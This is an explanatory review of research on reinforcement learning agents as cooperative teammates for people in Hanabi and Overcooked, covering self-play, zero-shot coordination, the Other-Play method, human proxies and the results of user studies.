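# Reinforcement learning agents as human teammates in cooperative games

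## Cooperative games, self-play and unfamiliar partners

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Researchers have long developed it on games, at first mainly competitive ones such as backgammon and Go. In a cooperative game all the players share one score, so a trained program can play as someone's teammate. Many such programs come close to a perfect score with copies of themselves but do much worse with people, who often find the programs' actions hard to interpret. Most experiments on this problem use either Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards, or Overcooked, a video game about cooks who share a kitchen.

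### Learning by playing with a copy

An agent is a program that receives an observation at each step, such as the cards in view or the positions of the cooks, and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed so far. In most modern RL agents, the policy is a neural network that gives each available action a probability. The network starts out acting more or less at random. As the agent plays and receives rewards, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. After many millions of steps, the policy can be very good, even though nobody has shown the agent an example of good play.

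An agent for a cooperative game needs a partner to train with, and the easiest partner to obtain is a copy of itself. Training this way is called self-play. The two players have policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is the average total reward they earn together. Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest $J$, which doesn't measure how well either policy would do with any other partner.

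This omission does little harm in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that all optimal policies in such games are interchangeable, at least against optimal opponents, so it doesn't matter which one training reaches. A weak opponent does no harm either. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to contrast this with the effect of a partner's mistake. In the competitive game, the agent plans for a payoff of 3 but gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for a payoff of 8, assuming its partner will do the same, but the partner turns the wrong way and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

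Cooperation can fail even when neither partner makes mistakes. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that must swerve left or right to avoid a collision. Two robots that train together will settle on one side, and either side works perfectly. But two robots from separate training runs will crash half the time.

### Hanabi, and what a hint means

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test problem for AI research. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on a stack, up to a maximum of 25. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they can see their partner's hand but not their own.

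On each turn a player does one of these:

- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in the partner's hand that match. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- **Discard.** The player throws away a card, draws a new one and recovers a token.
- **Play.** If the card is the next one its stack needs, it goes on the stack. If not, the card is lost, and so is one of the team's three lives. Completing a stack also recovers a token.

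The game ends when the players complete all five stacks, lose their third life, or have each taken one last turn after the deck runs out.

Papers differ on what a team scores when it loses its third life. The published rules give a score of 0, but much of the research counts the cards successfully played up to that point. A team that loses after 20 successful plays would score 0 in one paper and 20 in another, so average scores from different papers are not always comparable.

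Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players both the colour and rank of every card they need to play. Good teams infer more from a hint than its literal content.

Suppose the game has just begun, and Alice tells Bob that the second card from the left in his hand is red. If Bob takes the hint literally, he learns only the card's colour. If he sees no red cards in Alice's hand, his card could be any of the ten red cards, three of which are 1s. Playing it would have a 30% chance of succeeding and a 70% chance of losing a life, so a literal-minded Bob keeps the card and waits for a second hint.

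Now suppose that Alice and Bob both follow the conventions of the H-Group, a community of online players whose members agree on them before a game starts, according to H-Group's *About*. Under these conventions, a hint like Alice's normally means that the card is playable now, according to H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*. Bob plays the red 1 at once, which uses one token instead of two. A hint about the oldest card that nobody has yet hinted at can instead mean that Bob should not discard it. H-Group's *The 5 Save* gives the example of a "5" hint on that card.

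These are conventions in roughly the philosopher's sense. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises David Lewis's 1969 account, which remains the received view. On this account, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem for a group, where some other regularity could also have solved it. The standard example, also given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), is which side of the road a country drives on. A convention needs no explicit agreement, as in Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without discussing it. Hanabi hints fit this account because different groups of players define them differently, as H-Group's *The Two Types of Clues* notes.

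Still, the meaning of Alice's hint is less arbitrary than the choice of which side of the road to drive on. Bard and colleagues observe that beginners give and understand such hints in their first game. Bob can ask himself why Alice would use a token on that card if it were useless, and conclude that he should play it. He doesn't need to have read anything to do this, so the reasoning can work between strangers.

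An unfamiliar partner usually can't work out a code that two copies of an agent have stumbled on. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card is playable. This works between two copies, and self-play doesn't favor the human reading over it, but a person who hears "red" will look at the red card instead of the newest one.

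### Overcooked

Overcooked is a commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together. Carroll and colleagues built the simplified version that most research uses. Two cooks move around a small grid, where they put three onions into a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery gives both players a reward of 20, and the team tries to make as many deliveries as it can within a time limit, typically 400 timesteps. A cook has six actions: moving in four directions, standing still, and "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves depending on what the cook is facing.

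The rules are much simpler than Hanabi's, and both players see the whole kitchen. The hard part is sharing the space and the work, which the original five kitchens make difficult in different ways. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks constantly risk bumping into each other. In Coordination Ring, they walk around a loop and meet head-on if they go in opposite directions. Forced Coordination separates them so that neither can complete a soup alone. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a shorter path to different tasks, so the team does best if each takes the tasks that suit its side. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is more efficient than carrying them around, but this isn't obvious.

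Overcooked players also develop conventions, such as moving clockwise around the kitchen or having one player fetch onions while the other serves, but they do so without giving hints. They have to form these conventions while moving, because a player who stops to think, as one can after a hint in Hanabi, gets in someone's way. When Carroll's team tested agents trained only with copies of themselves, the agents played poorly with human partners.

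### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a one-move game to show what goes wrong. You and a stranger each choose one of ten levers. If you choose the same one, you both receive its payoff. Otherwise, you both get nothing. You can't talk, and the levers have no names or numbers that you both know.

If all ten levers give a reward of 1.0, you have no basis for choosing among them. You pick at random, match your partner one time in ten, and get an average reward of 0.1.

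If one of the ten levers pays 0.9 and the other nine pay 1.0, a self-play agent will choose one of the nine, because it controls both players and can match itself on any lever. Its self-play score is a perfect 1.0, but which of the nine it chooses depends on chance during training. Two agents from separate runs therefore have a one in nine chance of choosing the same lever.

| How the two players choose | Chance of a match | Average payoff |
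| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play agent with its own copy | 1 | 1.0 |
| Two separately trained self-play agents | 1/9 | 0.11 |
| Both choose the odd lever | 1 | 0.9 |

The odd lever pays 0.9 instead of 1.0, so it is worse for a pair that has practised together, but it is about eight times better for a pair that hasn't because it is the only lever that two strangers can both single out. Its payoff could fall almost to 0.11 before strangers would do better by choosing at random among the others. Hu and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulation with 30 training runs of each method. Self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed with separately trained partners. Agents trained with Other-Play, which stops them from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent options, chose the 0.9 lever and earned 0.9 both in training and with separately trained partners.

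Ordinary self-play can never learn to choose the 0.9 lever, even with longer training, more computing power or a better optimiser, because that choice is suboptimal under the self-play objective.

Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude the shared knowledge that human partners bring to a game, and let the players use only the game's structure. This matters a good deal for experiments with people. Real levers stand in a row, for example, and many people would probably choose the first. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the point by asking where to meet a friend you have lost in New York City. People can often find each other because they share knowledge about the place.

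### Kinds of unfamiliar partner

Testing an agent with partners it did not train with is called cross-play. The word covers several quite different tests.

The easiest test to run pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method, which differ in their random starting point (the "seed") and sometimes in the size or design of the network. In Hanabi, these pairs can fail in the same way as in the lever game. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a strong self-play method called the Simplified Action Decoder, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own copies, but only 2.52 with one another. In one case, an agent gave a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

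Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, call cooperation between agents trained by the same method from different random seeds necessary but not sufficient for cooperation with other partners. In Hanabi, agents from a self-play method that keeps choices more random during training scored 24.48 with themselves and 24.43 across seeds, close to the maximum of 25, but only 11.64 with bots trained on records of human games. The method made the agents' conventions consistent from one training run to the next, but they were not the conventions people use.

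A harder test uses agents that other people built by other methods, such as rule-based agents, which follow rules a programmer wrote, often copied from human practice. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained learning agents alongside rule-based ones and found that most learned to play well only with the partners they had met in training, but training with one rule-based partner produced a much more general policy.

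The remaining test is cross-play with people. Because that is slow and costly, researchers often substitute human proxies, which are models trained to imitate recorded human play, like the bots in the Hanabi comparison above. A proxy can play thousands of games overnight, but it usually doesn't learn its partner's habits as a person would.

### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner from the first game, with no joint practice. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the problem in this form, ask which training method several designers should all use if their agents will later have to cooperate. The designers may agree on a method, but each trains alone, and they can't compare the resulting policies.

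Ad hoc teamwork is an older research problem than zero-shot coordination, and its usual example is a robot that joins an existing football team. The robot must work with its teammates whatever their skill, and it typically learns about them as it plays. In zero-shot coordination, as Hu and colleagues define it, the policy is fixed before the partners meet, and the partner's designer was working on the same problem.

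In the lever game, the best choice depends on that last assumption. If your partner was built for strangers, the 0.9 lever is right. An ordinary self-play agent never pulls that lever, so choosing it with such a partner scores nothing, and the best you can do is pick one of the 1.0 levers and match one time in nine. Treutlein and colleagues use this contrast to separate the two problems.

A human player fits neither description well. People adapt during a game and try to be understood, but they weren't trained with an algorithm that the agent's designer chose. Pairing a person with a "zero-shot" agent therefore tests the agent outside the conditions its theory assumes. The test is fair, since people are the partners that matter, but a poor result doesn't refute the theory.

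Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the formal definition itself, using a variant of the lever game with two levers and two rounds. A match scores 1, a mismatch scores −1, and each player sees the other's choice after the first round. In the first round the players can only guess. If they match, two plans are equally good for the second round: both repeat their lever, or both switch. Either plan gives an expected total of 0.5 over the two rounds. If one player repeats and the other switches, the expected total is −0.5.

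Most people would surely repeat, but the rewards don't favour repeating, so a method that is optimal under the formal definition may break the tie with an arbitrary rule written into the shared code. Treutlein and colleagues prove that such a rule solves the problem as stated, which they take as a sign that the problem was stated badly. They propose that designers share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds, but concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

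Chirra and colleagues, by contrast, consider the usual definition too strict for many human activities, because people who have never played together often agree on something first. For example, strangers in a pickup football game decide who goes in goal, and Hanabi players who meet online may agree to use the H-Group's conventions.

### Measuring a partner

The obvious measure of a teammate is the team's score, which is objective and is what the agent was trained to maximise. But scores are noisy. Some Hanabi decks make 25 points impossible, so researchers either give the agents they are comparing the same decks or average over many games. The score also reflects both players' performance. A capable person can work around a bad partner, and gets better at it after a few games, which hides some of the partner's faults.

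In one common study design, each participant plays with only one kind of agent, so experience with one agent cannot affect play with another. The Overcooked study by Carroll and colleagues, which had 60 participants, used this design. In the other design, each participant plays with both agents, in an order that varies between participants. This removes differences in skill from the comparison and lets researchers ask people directly which partner they preferred.

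For people's opinions, studies mostly use agreement scales (Likert scales). The participant reads a statement and marks a number, often from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 7 for "strongly agree". Researchers phrase some statements negatively, so that a participant who ticks the same number all the way down the page gives himself away, and reverse those answers afterwards. Each statement is meant to capture some broader quality:

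| Quality | Meaning | What participants rate, for example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | Confidence that the agent will help you reach your goal when the outcome is uncertain and you depend on it | Whether they trust the agent |
| Fluency | How smoothly the partners' actions mesh | Whether they and the agent have good teamwork |
| Legibility | How easily a partner can infer the agent's intention from its actions | Whether they understand what the agent intends |
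| Predictability | How well the agent's actions match what its partner expects | Whether the agent is a reliable teammate |

Fluency also has objective measures, such as the share of time both partners are active at once. Many studies measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands and their own effort, frustration and performance.

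The distinction between legibility and predictability comes from robotics. Movement is predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible when it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for one of two cups that stand close together. The straight path is the most predictable, but it gives little indication of which cup the arm is reaching for until the last moment. Swinging wide to one side is less predictable but more legible, because an observer can tell early on which cup the arm will reach.

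In Hanabi, Alice's red hint is legible if Bob can work out what she wants him to do, even if he had expected her to discard. The questionnaires only roughly distinguish legibility from predictability. A player who calls an agent "unreliable" may mean that its moves surprised him or that it played badly.

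## Overcooked in 2019: agents trained on themselves meet people

By 2019, agents trained by playing other AI agents, often earlier versions of themselves, had done very well against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft. People play differently from anything these agents met in training, but Carroll and colleagues argued that the agents still did well because the games are competitive. They predicted that the same kind of training would produce poor teammates. Agents had also done well on mixed teams with people in Dota and Quake, but this may have reflected the agents' individual skill more than coordination.

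### Mistakes by opponents and by partners

The reasoning is easiest to follow when Carroll and colleagues' two small games, one competitive and one cooperative, are written out in full. In both, the agent chooses left or right, and the person sees that choice before making their own. The competitive game is zero-sum, so the person loses whatever the agent gains.

| Zero-sum game: agent's payoff | Person goes left | Person goes right | Agent plans for |
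| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent goes left | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Agent goes right | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The agent assumes that the person will make whichever reply hurts it most, so it goes right and plans for 3, and a mistake by the person can only raise this. In general, if $u(a, b)$ is the agent's payoff when it plays $a$ and the opponent replies with $b$, the agent can secure

$$v = \max_a \min_b u(a, b)$$

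and no reply, however strange, can push it below $v$. Self-play in competitive games should move an agent towards a policy with this guarantee, as co-author Rohin Shah explains in a forum post about the paper, *Human-AI Collaboration* (2019).

In the second game, the payoffs are the same but both players receive them.

| Shared-reward game: payoff to both | Person goes left | Person goes right | Agent plans for |
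| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent goes left | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Agent goes right | 3 | 7 | 7 |

An agent that has only played with a faultless copy of itself assumes its partner will make the best reply rather than the worst. It goes left, aiming for 8 points, but a wrong reply leaves both players with 1. Going right would have scored 7 with a perfect partner and at least 3 with any partner.

The better move depends on how often the partner makes mistakes. If the person picks the wrong reply with probability $p$, the average reward is $8 - 7p$ for going left and $7 - 4p$ for going right, so going left is better only if $p$ is below one third. The agent can't learn from self-play whether people make mistakes that rarely.

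Planning for the worst possible partner, as the competitive agent plans for the worst possible opponent, would work quite well in the table above but would be useless in Overcooked. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that a hostile partner could stand at the serving counter and prevent every delivery. The guaranteed score is therefore zero whatever the agent does, so the agent needs some idea of what its partner is likely to do.

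### Building a human proxy

Carroll and colleagues got that idea from recorded games, using behaviour cloning, one of the simplest ways to imitate a player. A neural network takes a description of the kitchen at one timestep and assigns a probability to each of the six actions. Training raises the probability of the action the person took. If the network gave that action probability $q$, its error is $-\log q$, which is small when $q$ is near 1 and grows quickly as $q$ approaches 0. The network receives no reward for soup, so it copies good and bad moves alike.

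The recordings came from pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The team discarded incomplete games and those that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 timesteps long. Because there was so little data, the team gave the network 64 hand-chosen features, such as the player's position relative to the nearest onion and the nearest pot, rather than the raw grid.

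For each kitchen, the team randomly split the games into two groups and trained a separate human proxy on each. One proxy was a training partner for agents, and the other stood in for a person in the tests, so an agent could not score well just by memorising the habits of its test partner. Both proxies still imitated people from the same small pool.

The proxies were crude and sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the team added a rule that made them act at random after three timesteps in the same position. When paired with copies of themselves, most of them scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

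To train an agent with a proxy, the team froze the proxy and treated it as part of the game environment. The agent learned to play with it using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used RL method that the team also used for self-play.

Training with the proxy from the start didn't work well. In most kitchens, an agent that began with a competent proxy never learned to play properly, and the proxy earned the reward alone. The team therefore first trained the agent with a copy of itself, then gradually replaced the copy with the proxy. This wasn't necessary in Forced Coordination, where the proxy can't earn any reward alone.

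### Scores with proxies and with people

The main comparison involved these agents:

| Agent | Training partner |
| --- | --- |
| Self-play | A copy of itself |
| Population-based | The members of a group of three agents, in which altered copies of the best regularly replaced the worst |
| Human-aware | A copy of itself at first, then the training proxy |
| Imitation | None, since this is the training proxy itself |
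| Gold standard | The test proxy |

In simulation, each agent played 400-timestep games with the test proxy. Carroll and colleagues report the scores as bar charts, without exact figures in the text. The self-play and population-based agents did extremely well with agents like themselves, but struggled even to match the imitation agent when paired with the test proxy. The human-aware agent did better with the proxy than either of them and came closer to the gold standard.

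The gold-standard agent's score shows how much of the drop was unavoidable. The agent had trained with the same proxy used in the test, but it still scored below a pair of self-play agents because the proxy was a weaker player. The rest of the self-play agent's shortfall came from playing badly with that partner.

In two kitchens, the team also tried a planner, a program that calculates a near-optimal joint plan and recalculates it after every step. It scored higher with a copy of itself than the RL agents did with theirs. Its score also fell sharply with the proxy, largely because the proxy moved more slowly than the plan required. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did better. But a planner that used the slightly different training proxy as its model could do much worse, because it and the test proxy got stuck in loops. It sometimes scored lower than the planner that assumed a perfect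 partner.

Each of the 60 human participants played all five kitchens with either the self-play, the population-based or the human-aware agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Across all the kitchens, its advantage over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-based agent (p < 0.01) was statistically significant. In some kitchens, a person playing with the human-aware agent did significantly better than two people playing together.

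These figures leave out 41 games. Some were broken, but in many others the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out what would make it fail. When the team put the uncooperative games back in, the advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Leaving them out is reasonable for a study of people who are trying to cooperate, but a partner that only works with such people isn't very robust.

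The human-aware agent's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll's team guessed that this was because people adapted to their partners and the proxy didn't. Such adaptation helps the self-play agent most, since it has the most habits for a partner to work around.

### Waiting, colliding and blocking

Carroll and colleagues watched the games and described how the agents failed, although they didn't count how often each failure occurred.

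The Asymmetric Advantages layout has two pots. The self-play agents had learned to use only the top one, while people used both. An agent would wait for its human partner, who was busy filling the bottom pot, to serve the soup from the top one. The human-aware agent had learned to use either pot, depending on the situation.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-based agents usually relied on both players moving in one direction around the loop for each part of the task. People had no preferred direction, and when an agent and a person met head-on, the agent kept walking into the person until the person gave way. The human-aware agent tended to adapt to the person's route when it carried onions, but when it carried a plate to collect soup, it took the shorter path even if someone was in the way.

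The self-play agents had a smaller problem in Cramped Room. After picking up a soup, they always went right and then down to the serving counter, even when a person standing in the top right corner was blocking the way. They could have gone down first. People noticed and learned to keep out of that corner, so the problem hurt the team's performance less than it might have.

Training with a proxy had drawbacks of its own. The human-aware agent left most of the hard work to its partner when it played from one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages. It also couldn't learn to take advantage of people's ability to adapt, because the proxy never adapted.

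In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tried the agents that Carroll's team had put online. When a person left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents, including the human-aware ones, stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they could still have made soup.

### Were the kitchens a test of coordination?

Conference reviewers of the paper by Carroll and colleagues raised some of the objections early. One asked for a larger user study and more varied environments, and noted that the error bars were clearly apart in only two kitchens. Another called the human model basic and pointed out that people seemed to have played the kitchens in a fixed order. The fixed order doesn't bias the comparison between agents, since every group had it, but it makes the comparison between kitchens less reliable because people had more practice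 by the time they reached the last one.

Later work supports the criticism that the proxies are weak. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu and colleagues (2023) plotted games by cloned models next to the original human games in three of the kitchens, and the models covered only part of what people did. An agent's high score with a proxy may therefore be little evidence of how well it would do with people who play in less common ways.

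Average scores can also miss rare failures. Knott and colleagues adapted unit tests from software engineering, which check a program on specific cases. They placed agents in situations with an obvious right response, such as when a soup is ready but the partner has walked away from the keyboard. No RL agent passed more than 65% of the tests. A hand-designed planning agent passed 86% of the tests on unusual kitchen states and 95% of those on partner behaviour that required no memory to handle. Starting the RL agents' training from more varied states improved their test results but lowered their average reward, so a researcher looking only at average reward would have concluded that the change made the agents worse.

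A more basic objection is that the human-aware agent may have won without learning anything about humans. The proxy behaved more erratically than a trained agent, so training with it exposed the human-aware agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility themselves but thought it unlikely, partly because planners can handle any state and still did badly with the proxy.

Gessler and colleagues tested a version of this idea with AI partners. In their toy example, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd- or even-numbered bulb depending on the animal, so Bob can always tell which animal she saw without any agreed convention. But a Bob trained in self-play sees only the few bulbs his training partner uses, and fails when a stranger presses a different button. He lacks experience of those states, which is a different problem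 from disagreeing about what a signal means.

To see which problem Overcooked poses, the researchers trained ten standard self-play agents and ten that started each training game from a state sampled from earlier games, including games between different agents. The second group still trained only with copies of themselves. The table gives average scores, where cross-play pairs agents from separate runs of the same method.

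| Kitchen | Ordinary agents, self-play | Ordinary agents, cross-play | Varied starts, cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Gessler's team concluded that most of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar states and that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The scores in Forced Coordination support this, but those in Coordination Ring are less clear. There, the agents trained with varied starts scored 269 when paired with their own copies, 71 points more than when paired with one another. The direction of travel, clockwise or anticlockwise, is a real convention, and experience of more states doesn't settle which direction to use.

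The result also doesn't carry over directly to people. In Cramped Room, ordinary self-play agents lost almost nothing when they switched to separately trained partners, yet people could easily confuse the 2019 agents there. That kitchen mostly tests collision avoidance, and agents from different runs apparently move in compatible ways, but people don't always move like them.

A good score also doesn't prove that the players cooperated. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) had 36 people play with four agents from later training methods, and counted how often one player put something down that the other then used to make soup. This count correlated closely with the score in Forced Coordination (0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (0.19), where cooperation is optional. The agents in Counter Circuit missed 70% to 98% of the openings people gave them. Some of those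 openings may have been accidental, since people don't always leave an onion on a counter for their partner to use. But the agents also missed at least three quarters of the openings from a scripted partner whose whole strategy was to pass onions.

### Changes to the benchmark

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination have used Overcooked, and that almost all of them vary the partner but not the kitchen. Later versions of the benchmark added variety. Knott and colleagues designed four new kitchens to check that their tests didn't just suit the old ones. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) kept all the original kitchens except Cramped Room, and added three kitchens and more recipes. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024) tests whether agents can cope with kitchens they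 haven't seen, and agents trained with the methods it evaluated mostly couldn't.

Gessler and colleagues changed the game itself in OvercookedV2. Cooks see only a limited area around them, their starting positions can vary, and there are several recipes. Sometimes only one cook can see the current recipe and has to tell the other what to make. In some kitchens, the cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both players for a small points penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing a code that a separately trained partner can't read, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter.

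Other kitchens have no such button, and the cooks learn only whether a delivery was correct. Two strangers must then work out a code during the game, so no fixed policy is enough. More varied starting states had helped a lot in the old kitchens, but they left large gaps between self-play and cross-play in the new ones. None of the methods Gessler's team tried closed these gaps. In 2026, Chirra and colleagues had coding agents write policies that did far better.

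## Hanabi in 2021: equal scores, and a preference for the rule-based partner

The Overcooked experiments mostly judged agents by the team's score. Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), also asked people what they thought of their partners. Each of their 29 participants played Hanabi with SmartBot, a rule-based agent, and with an RL agent trained by Other-Play, the method that picked the 0.9 lever in the lever game. The researchers detected no difference in score, and participants preferred SmartBot. The researchers had expected participants to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it.

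### How Other-Play works

A private colour code, such as "red" for "play your newest card", works in self-play because both copies of the agent learn it in the same training run. Other-Play makes such codes useless by relabelling the colours during training.

The method relies on Hanabi's five colours being interchangeable. Swapping red and blue on every card, for example, would not change the rules or the possible scores. At the start of each training game, the program randomly picks one of the 120 ways to relabel the colours for each player, and each then sees and plays its own relabelled version of the same game.

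Suppose cards that look red to the first player look blue to the second. When the first player hints "red", the second receives the hint "blue" about the same cards. The literal information is still correct, because those cards look blue to the second player and belong on the stack that it sees as blue. A private code no longer works, because a "red" hint can be received as any of the five colours from one game to the next. The agent earns more reward if it uses hints in ways that work whatever names the colours have.

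Where self-play maximises the pair's average reward, $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, Other-Play looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi} \left[ J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2)) \right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, $\phi$ is drawn at random from $\Phi$, and $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the partner's policy under that relabelling. Giving both players the same relabelling never changes their score, so only the mismatch between their labels affects it. Hu and colleagues use this to prove that the average in the formula is the same as if each player drew a relabelling independently. Other-Play therefore scores a policy as if the two players shared a general strategy but made the arbitrary colour choices separately.

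A programmer can add Other-Play to any self-play method. Hu's team added it to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the self-play method whose agents had failed with one another. They also tried training the network on an extra task, predicting whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown. In the table, cross-play pairs agents from separate runs of the same method.

| Training method | Average in self-play | Average in cross-play |
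| --- | --- | --- |
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + prediction exercise | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The prediction exercise alone raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play alone did, perhaps because it leads agents to act on the information they have about the cards. Combining the two raised scores the most, and Siu's team used an agent trained this way.

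### Codes that survive relabelling

Other-Play only removes codes that depend on which colour a player names. One of the SAD + Other-Play agents used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours doesn't affect this code, because it only turns one colour hint into another. It also doesn't affect codes that use ranks, such as a "3" hint that means "play your newest card". Hu's team didn't shuffle the ranks because they aren't interchangeable, as a 1 has to go on a stack before a 2.

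Siu and colleagues cite the fifth-card code as an example of a code that a person couldn't read without watching the agent for a long time, although they describe it as a signal to discard the card. Hu's team found the code in an agent trained without the prediction exercise, so it isn't direct evidence about the agent Siu's participants played with.

Treutlein and colleagues identify a different weakness in Other-Play. Several incompatible policies can tie for the best score under its objective, as in their two-round lever game. Other-Play gives no consistent way to choose among them, so two training runs can still learn different conventions.

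### The first games with people

Hu's team tested their best Other-Play agent with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with this agent and one with a strong self-play agent, in random order. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, to reduce the effect of luck.

People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points scored before a loss. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three (p = 0.004). Pairs of people on the website Hanab.live average 17 points, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), though those players may have had more practice.

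This was good evidence that Other-Play agents do better than self-play agents when paired with humans, but much weaker evidence of how they compare with hand-written rules. The closest comparison Hu's team could cite was a rule-based agent that scored about 15 points in a separate experiment. They also measured only scores, so nobody knew whether people had liked the agent.

### SmartBot

Siu's team chose Arthur O'Dwyer's SmartBot for the comparison because it had the highest self-play score of any rule-based agent and its code was easy to obtain. In tests by Bard and colleagues, two copies of SmartBot playing together averaged 22.99 points and got a perfect 25 in about 30% of games.

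SmartBot tracks what everyone at the table can work out about each card separately from what it can work out from its own view. This lets it act on facts that its partner doesn't know it has. Suppose hints have narrowed one of its cards to the yellow 2 or the green 2, and only the yellow 2 is playable. SmartBot sees both green 2s in its partner's hand, so its own card must be yellow. The partner can't see those green 2s and might spend a hint token to identify the card, but SmartBot plays it first and saves the token.

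SmartBot's weakness is that it interprets every move as if another SmartBot had made it. A partner who follows different rules can lead it to form false beliefs, or even to rule out every possible identity for one of its own cards. When Bard's team paired it with learned agents, SmartBot crashed in every game because the agents made moves that it assumed nobody would make. Simple fixes let the pairs finish their games, but they scored zero points.

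Judging by its design and test record, the Other-Play agent should have been a much better partner for a stranger than SmartBot. It was designed to play with agents it had not encountered before, and it had already done reasonably well with people. Siu's team found no earlier tests of SmartBot with people or with other kinds of agent. However, a 241-person follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), describes SmartBot as using common human conventions.

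### The experiment

The 29 adults took part by video call, in sessions lasting 1.5 to 2.5 hours. After an introduction to the rules and a short practice game, each participant played three games with one agent and then three with the other. The researchers varied the order and didn't tell participants which agent they were playing with. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another worth $50.

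After every game, participants rated 12 statements from 1 to 7, such as "I understand the agent's intentions" and "I do not trust the agent". After all six games, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents, including which they preferred, which they trusted more and which was the better player.

Before the experiment, participants also rated their own experience with Hanabi from 1 to 7. Siu's team had tried to recruit people with a range of experience, but 19 of the 29 rated themselves 6 or 7. The team called these 19 experts and the other ten novices, although a "novice" could have chosen a rating as high as 5.

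### Scores

The choice of agent had no statistically significant effect on the score (p = 0.709). If the two agents were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 71% of the time. Self-rated experience had no significant effect either (p = 0.221). Scores rose from the first set of three games to the second (p = 0.009), which Siu's team attributed to people adapting as they played.

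The study didn't detect a difference between the agents' scores, but it wasn't sensitive enough to show that they were equally good. The estimated rise in score between the first and second sets of games was about 5.3 points, with a standard error of about 2. Each participant's six games were split evenly between the two agents, as they were between the two sets, so the estimate for the agents may have been about as precise. If so, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 3 points per game.

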